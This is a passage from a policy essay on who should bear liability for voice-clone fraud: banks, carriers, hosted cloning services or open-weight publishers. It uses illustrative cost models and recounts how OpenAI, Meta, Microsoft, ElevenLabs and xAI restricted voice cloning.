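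A bank can stop a payment whether the caller used a clone, a human mimic or no disguise. The recipient's bank provides the account that the fraudster uses, and Frontier found that the scheme's new incentive was clearest there. The victim's bank has a harder job because its customer insists on paying. An official reply to Singapore's parliament, reposted by Mondo Visione (2026), notes that many of the payments banks flag are legitimate, and that holding suspicious ones for 24 hours has already inconvenienced honest customers.

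A hosted cloning service can act earlier and perhaps more cheaply, by refusing to clone the daughter's voice before anyone calls her mother. But it can affect only frauds that use a cloned voice, and some of the fraudsters it refuses will switch to an open-weight model. Making the publisher of such a model pay for each fraud would mainly affect whether it releases the model at all.

Calabresi's argument also depends on the right company having to pay. In the invented figures used earlier for negligence, each new voice carried an expected fraud loss of $2. If victims could trace only one fraud in 50 to the service, it would expect to pay 4 cents per voice, so a $1 check would cost it more than it saved. A court could in theory multiply the damages by 50 to make up for the untraced cases, but ordinary damages cover only the victim's own loss. It would be more practical for a regulator to fine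 the service for leaving out the check, because that wouldn't require tracing a call. Banks are easier to identify, since the record of each transfer shows which two institutions handled it.

Phone carriers have more loss to prevent than their share of cases suggests. In the UK Finance figures for the first half of 2026, scams that began over telecoms networks made up 16% of APP cases but 33% of losses, or about £4,700 per case, compared with £1,300 for scams that began online. A carrier can cheaply block a false number or a burst of thousands of calls. It can do much less about a single call from an ordinary phone, and few people would want it to listen to their calls.

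Other companies can still be liable if the bank pays first. The EU's platform rule lets a payment firm that has refunded a customer recover the money from a company that ignored a report of the fraud. A similar rule could cover a hosted cloning service that kept serving a user after a report of fraud. The bank would still have to show which service made the voice, but it handles many more fraud claims than any one victim, so it is more likely to notice when several lead back to the same service.

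## How liability affects decisions to release voice models

A provider that expects to pay damages for fraud committed with its model can add safeguards, restrict who uses the model, or not release it. Its choice depends on how much it would gain from release and how likely victims are to win in court.

### A simple model of the decision

A developer that considers only its own finances will release a model when

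G > S + p × D

where G is its expected gain, S is the cost of safeguards, D is the damages it would owe if every defrauded person sued and won, and p is the chance of being held liable. Across many frauds, p is the share of the losses that victims recover from the developer.

The table uses invented yearly figures, in millions of dollars, and assumes for now that victims can trace every fraud. The cost of safeguards includes business lost when customers give up or have to wait for access. The last three columns show what the developer has left under each rule.

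| Type of release | Gain | Safeguards | Fraud losses | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted, tick box only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Hosted, staged access and consent check | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Open-weight | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Under a negligence rule, leaving out the safeguards is careless because they cost $2 million and prevent $4.5 million of losses. The safeguards would have stopped three in four frauds, so each victim can show that they would probably have stopped the fraud against her. The tick-box service therefore pays the full $6 million. The open-weight figure is based on the assumption that courts wouldn't treat publication itself as careless.

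Without liability, the developer earns most by leaving out the safeguards, but under either liability rule it earns more by including them. Only strict liability would make the open-weight release lose money.

Withholding the open model could still leave everyone else worse off. Suppose that free use of the model would be worth $10 million to researchers, patients and small studios, while the developer would gain $3 million and fraud would cause $4 million in losses. Release would be worth $9 million overall, but the developer would refuse because its liability for the fraud would exceed its own gain. A developer that gives its model away also can't raise prices to cover claims, as a hosted service can.

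### Why the incentive is weaker in practice

Few victims can trace a clone to its source. If they recover only one dollar in 50 of their losses, the tick-box service pays $120,000 instead of $6 million and keeps $9.88 million, well above the $8 million or so it would keep with safeguards. Safeguards would be more profitable only if victims recovered more than a third of their losses under negligence, or about 44% under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because a careful company owes nothing, but under strict liability it still pays for the frauds that get through.

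A company also can't pay more than it has. If the owners withdraw the profits and leave $1 million in the business, the tick-box service can lose at most $1 million, even if victims trace every fraud. It does better without safeguards under either rule. The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

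Publishers abroad are even harder to reach, because a victim who wins in a US court may have to enforce the judgment in the publisher's own country. Alibaba has US business to lose, but an anonymous volunteer who posts a model from overseas usually doesn't, so p for the volunteer is close to zero under any liability rule.

### What developers have done

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company at first released only preset voices based on professional actors, in ChatGPT in September 2023 and for developers two months later. In March 2024 it announced that a few partners were testing voice cloning. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) attributes this caution to "the potential for synthetic voice misuse".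 Partners had to get the speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they couldn't let individual users create their own voices.

Access is wider now but still restricted. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, wrote that OpenAI limited cloning to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology". According to its current documentation, OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker reading a consent phrase, rejects voice samples that don't match that recording, and allows each customer up to 20 cloned voices. The phrase is the same for everyone who uses a given language, so a fraudster could in principle fake the recording with a clone from another service. They would first have to be approved as a customer, which is probably harder.

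Meta announced its Voicebox model in June 2023 and published a paper and audio samples, but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. It doesn't appear to have released them since.

Microsoft kept one cloning model, VALL-E 2, private and published another. It describes VALL-E 2 as purely a research project. In *VALL-E Family*, the company warns that people could use the model to impersonate a specific speaker or fool voice identification, and says it has no plans for a product or wider public access.

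Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. It said in the model card, reproduced in a later re-upload on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the generated speech would carry a hidden watermark and an audible notice that it was made by AI. Eleven days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft's *VibeVoice-TTS* now has the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions.

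The withdrawal came too late to stop the model from spreading. A community backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), was made on 4 September and has since added a way to retrain the model on a new voice. Microsoft disabled its own download of the larger version, but anyone can still get it from other accounts, for example through Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. Microsoft still hosts the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*.

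Microsoft was more careful when it released its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025. It supplied a fixed set of voices in an encoded form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes and partly for speed, and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team. A plaintiff in a design defect case could cite this as evidence that an open model with fixed voices is practical.

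ElevenLabs started with few restrictions and added more after its cloning tool was abused. It opened the tool to the public in January 2023, and users of the forum 4chan soon made clones of celebrities' voices read hate speech. *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that journalists at The Verge cloned Joe Biden's voice and had it announce an invasion of Russia. In a tweet, ElevenLabs (2023) suggested checking payment details or identity, having the speaker read a prompted text, or manually approving every clone.

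ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts" for the misuse of its voice-cloning tool, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. It restricted cloning to paying customers, the least demanding of the measures it had considered. A year later, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, Fortune (2024) noted that cloning on the platform required a credit card.

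ElevenLabs has since adopted the second idea for at least some clones. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes comparing an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. The company has also begun adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. But ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions compulsory verification only for Professional Voice Cloning, one of its cloning products. That may be why Consumer Reports could clone a voice there after making only a declaration.

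Open-weight publishers differ on whether to watermark their models' output. Resemble AI's Chatterbox, released in 2025, watermarks everything it generates, while F5-TTS, released by researchers in Shanghai in 2024, has no built-in watermark. Chatterbox's watermark does little to stop a determined fraudster, who can delete the step that adds it.

| Model or service | Reason the developer gave for restrictions | Position in late 2026 |
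| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's voice cloning | Potential misuse | Approved customers only, with a consent recording |
| Meta's Voicebox | Risk of misuse | Model and code apparently still private |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2 | Research project, with a risk of impersonation | No product or wider access planned |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice-TTS | Use that didn't match its purpose | Code withdrawn, but weights and copies still available |
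| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | Growing misuse | On sale to the public, with blocked voices and some live checks |

### Whether liability was a reason

None of these developers cited liability in the statements above, but their lawyers may still have influenced the decisions. A company gains nothing by announcing that it fears lawsuits, and even its warnings about misuse can help a plaintiff show that it foresaw the harm. For example, a victim suing Microsoft over a different cloning product could quote the company's statement that a version of VALL-E 2 for real-world speakers "should include a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves".

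The timing of these decisions offers little support for a legal explanation. OpenAI announced its limited preview four weeks after the FTC proposed its supplier clause, § 461.5, but the FTC shelved the clause that December. A year later, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, which may have significantly limited suppliers' liability, according to Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*. OpenAI was still restricting cloning that month. Microsoft withdrew the VibeVoice code about nine months after the FTC shelved the clause. Concern about reputation fits these decisions at least as well, particularly for OpenAI, which mentioned that 2024 was an election year.

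xAI offers voice cloning only in the United States and excludes Illinois, according to its *Custom Voices*. This is the best hint that the law influences release decisions. xAI doesn't explain the restrictions, but a likely reason for excluding Illinois is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. If a company collects people's voiceprints without written consent, the act lets them sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving fraud or financial loss. If so, a small but predictable liability to speakers affected xAI's release more than the much larger losses of fraud victims, for which it is unlikely to pay.

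### The dispute over chilled development

The FTC's proposed supplier clause prompted argument about whether liability would discourage useful products. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, told the agency that nearly all AI developers have "reason to know" that people can use generative AI for illegal impersonation. On that reading, a general awareness of fraud would be enough to make a developer liable.

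Miers (2024), writing for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, gave the example of someone altering a model that imitates Benjamin Franklin to impersonate Biden. She feared that everyone who had worked on the original could be liable for failing to foresee this. She argued that penalties would then deter volunteers from sharing open-source work and investors from funding AI startups, possibly leading to "another AI Winter", a long period of stalled progress. That seems exaggerated for a rule about impersonation. Her evidence on investors was a 2019 report that they favour US startups because American law is friendly to online intermediaries. This shows that liability matters to investors, but not how much this clause would have affected them.

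Compliance costs were the other main complaint. SIIA's *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024) argued that platforms would have to monitor billions of posts or else moderate less so that nobody could say they had reason to know about a fraud. The trade group also objected that the FTC hadn't estimated the cost of monitoring. According to the Federal Register, Andreessen Horowitz also disputed the FTC's statement that the amendments wouldn't create any compliance costs. These objections were fair, since holding a company responsible for what it had reason to know gives it some reason to monitor. But SIIA was mostly describing social networks. A cloning service has far fewer new voices to check than a social network has posts, and each voice arrives as a separate request.

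EPIC (2024) and its partner organizations replied that penalties have to exceed what companies earn by ignoring fraud. They argued that fining the fraudsters isn't enough, partly because some of the people making the calls are victims of trafficking. Their example was Match Group, the owner of a dating site. The FTC alleged in 2019 that the site sold subscriptions using messages from accounts it had already flagged as fraudulent, while blocking those accounts from contacting paying subscribers.

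The example fits a company that earns money from each contact with a fraudster. A cloning service earns only a subscription fee from a fraudster, which is small compared with the harm. It benefits more from keeping honest customers, who might leave if it asked them to do more than tick a box. The service may therefore be careless without wanting fraudsters as customers, though a penalty can still change its decision.

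The two sides were also partly arguing about different standards. EPIC defended liability for companies that "should have known", including any that should have detected fraud from data they held. The FTC's draft used the phrase "reason to know", which SIIA took to mean what a reasonable person would infer from information they already have. A company might protect itself under that narrower meaning by collecting less information, as SIIA warned, but avoiding the information would be no defence under EPIC's standard.

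The FTC shelved the clause, so it never settled the factual dispute. Zyphra, an American company, published open-weight cloning models in February 2025 and November 2026, so the existing risk of liability doesn't stop every US developer. These releases don't show what a stricter rule would have done. The trade groups also had some interest in reducing fraud. Engine (2024), which represents startups, accepted that its members benefit when less impersonation fraud makes consumers more trusting.

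### Whether fraud would move to open-weight models

If the law required every hosted service to verify consent, some fraudsters would look for another service and some would run a model themselves. Lawmakers could deal with those who switch services by applying the duty to any company that sells access, including one that runs someone else's open model. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Support Proposed Rule to Establish Legal Liability for AI Fraud* reports that consumer groups asked the FTC to extend the duty in this way. A service based abroad could still escape it.

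Duties on hosted services cannot reach fraudsters who run open models themselves. Open models already clone voices well, so the number of these fraudsters depends on how hard the models are to install. Even the magician who cloned Biden's voice, who knew AI tools, reportedly used ElevenLabs, a hosted service. A gang that defrauds people every day can pay someone to set up an open model once and then use it for thousands of calls. As open models become easier to install, consent checks on hosted services will stop fewer casual fraudsters too.

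In the invented figures above, safeguards cost $2 million and block $4.5 million of losses. They would still be worth their cost if up to about 55% of the blocked losses reappeared elsewhere. Nobody has measured how much actually does. A duty on hosted services looks worthwhile if the check is cheap, but the case for requiring an expensive check is weak without better evidence.

Liability can also lead developers to release open weights. Suppose a company would earn $6 million from a hosted service before paying $2 million for safeguards and $1.5 million for the fraud losses that remain. If the law required the safeguards and imposed strict liability only on hosted services, the company would keep $2.5 million. It could make $3 million by publishing the weights instead. A rule meant to reduce fraud would then have led the company to release a model that nobody can control.

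Applying strict liability to publishers too would remove that advantage, but it would prevent less fraud than the damages publishers owed would imply. Once several good models are freely available, most fraudsters would respond to the withholding of one more by using the others. Meta's decision not to release Voicebox in 2023 probably did more to prevent fraud than the same decision would now.

### Safe harbours

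A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. SIIA complained that the FTC's clause had no such protection for companies with systems to prevent misuse. For a hosted cloning service, the conditions could be a live consent check, a limit on repeated attempts, logs kept for a fixed period, and a prompt response to reports of fraud. The company would know what the law expects, and a fraud that got past a good check wouldn't lead to a lawsuit.

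The conditions for liability protection would need to cover how well a service's check works. If a rule only required users to read a script aloud, Speechify would meet it even though its software didn't compare the recording with the script. An independent tester could try to get past each service's check with recordings and synthetic speech, and the regulator could make protection depend on the result.

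A safe harbour is also worth no more to a provider than the liability it removes. The tick-box service wouldn't spend $2 million on safeguards to avoid paying $120,000 a year, so legislators would first have to expose it to larger losses, for example through regulatory fines.

SIIA's alternative wording would have had the opposite effect. It would have made a supplier liable only after it received notice that a specific individual intended to use its product for impersonation. Victims seldom know which service made the voice, so few could have given that notice, and a service with no safeguards would have had nearly as much protection from liability as a careful one.

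A safe harbour for open-weight publishers could cover models with fixed voices, like VibeVoice-Realtime. It would give publishers a reason to leave out the cloning component, but researchers who need it would lose access.

### Staged access

Staged access means starting with a few known users and admitting more as the developer learns how people misuse the model. Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice-TTS within eleven days, but others had already copied the files. With a hosted trial first, the company could have closed the accounts involved and changed the design before deciding whether to publish. Once an open-weight model is published, such information comes too late to be useful because the developer cannot recall the copies.

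Delaying release also hurts the people waiting for access. One of OpenAI's early partners, a health system in Rhode Island, restored a young brain tumour patient's voice with Voice Engine, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Somebody with the same condition but no connection to an approved organization would have had to use another company's product. A compulsory trial period would be easier for OpenAI or Microsoft to afford than for a startup or a university group.

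A court could treat a staged release as evidence of reasonable care without requiring one. Under a negligence rule, this would reward developers for testing their models before publication. A developer that did not stage its release could still defend itself by showing that its model added little to what was already available.

### Mandatory insurance

Compulsory insurance deals with companies that are too poor to pay damages. A cloning service would have to carry, say, $10 million of cover before it could sell to the public, much as drivers must insure their cars. Victims with valid claims could then collect, and if insurers charged less for a good consent check, even a company with few assets would have a reason to have one. Shavell's later work suggests that this incentive depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the company is. Otherwise the insurer charges everyone the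 same, and the company has little reason to prevent claims that the insurer will pay.

Insurers could test a hosted service's consent check fairly easily, but they have almost no claims history for setting prices. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they wouldn't normally cover a defrauded person's lost money. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance doesn't help with tracing either. If victims recover one dollar in 50, the tick-box service's fair premium is about $120,000 plus the insurer's costs, and even a full discount wouldn't pay for a $2 million consent check.

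The insurance requirement could effectively bar volunteers from releasing open-weight models. A student who publishes a model for free can't buy $10 million of cover, and would have to give up the project or post it anonymously. Legislators could limit the requirement to companies that sell access to their models. That would include hosted services, whose safeguards an insurer can inspect, but it wouldn't help people defrauded by someone running a model privately.
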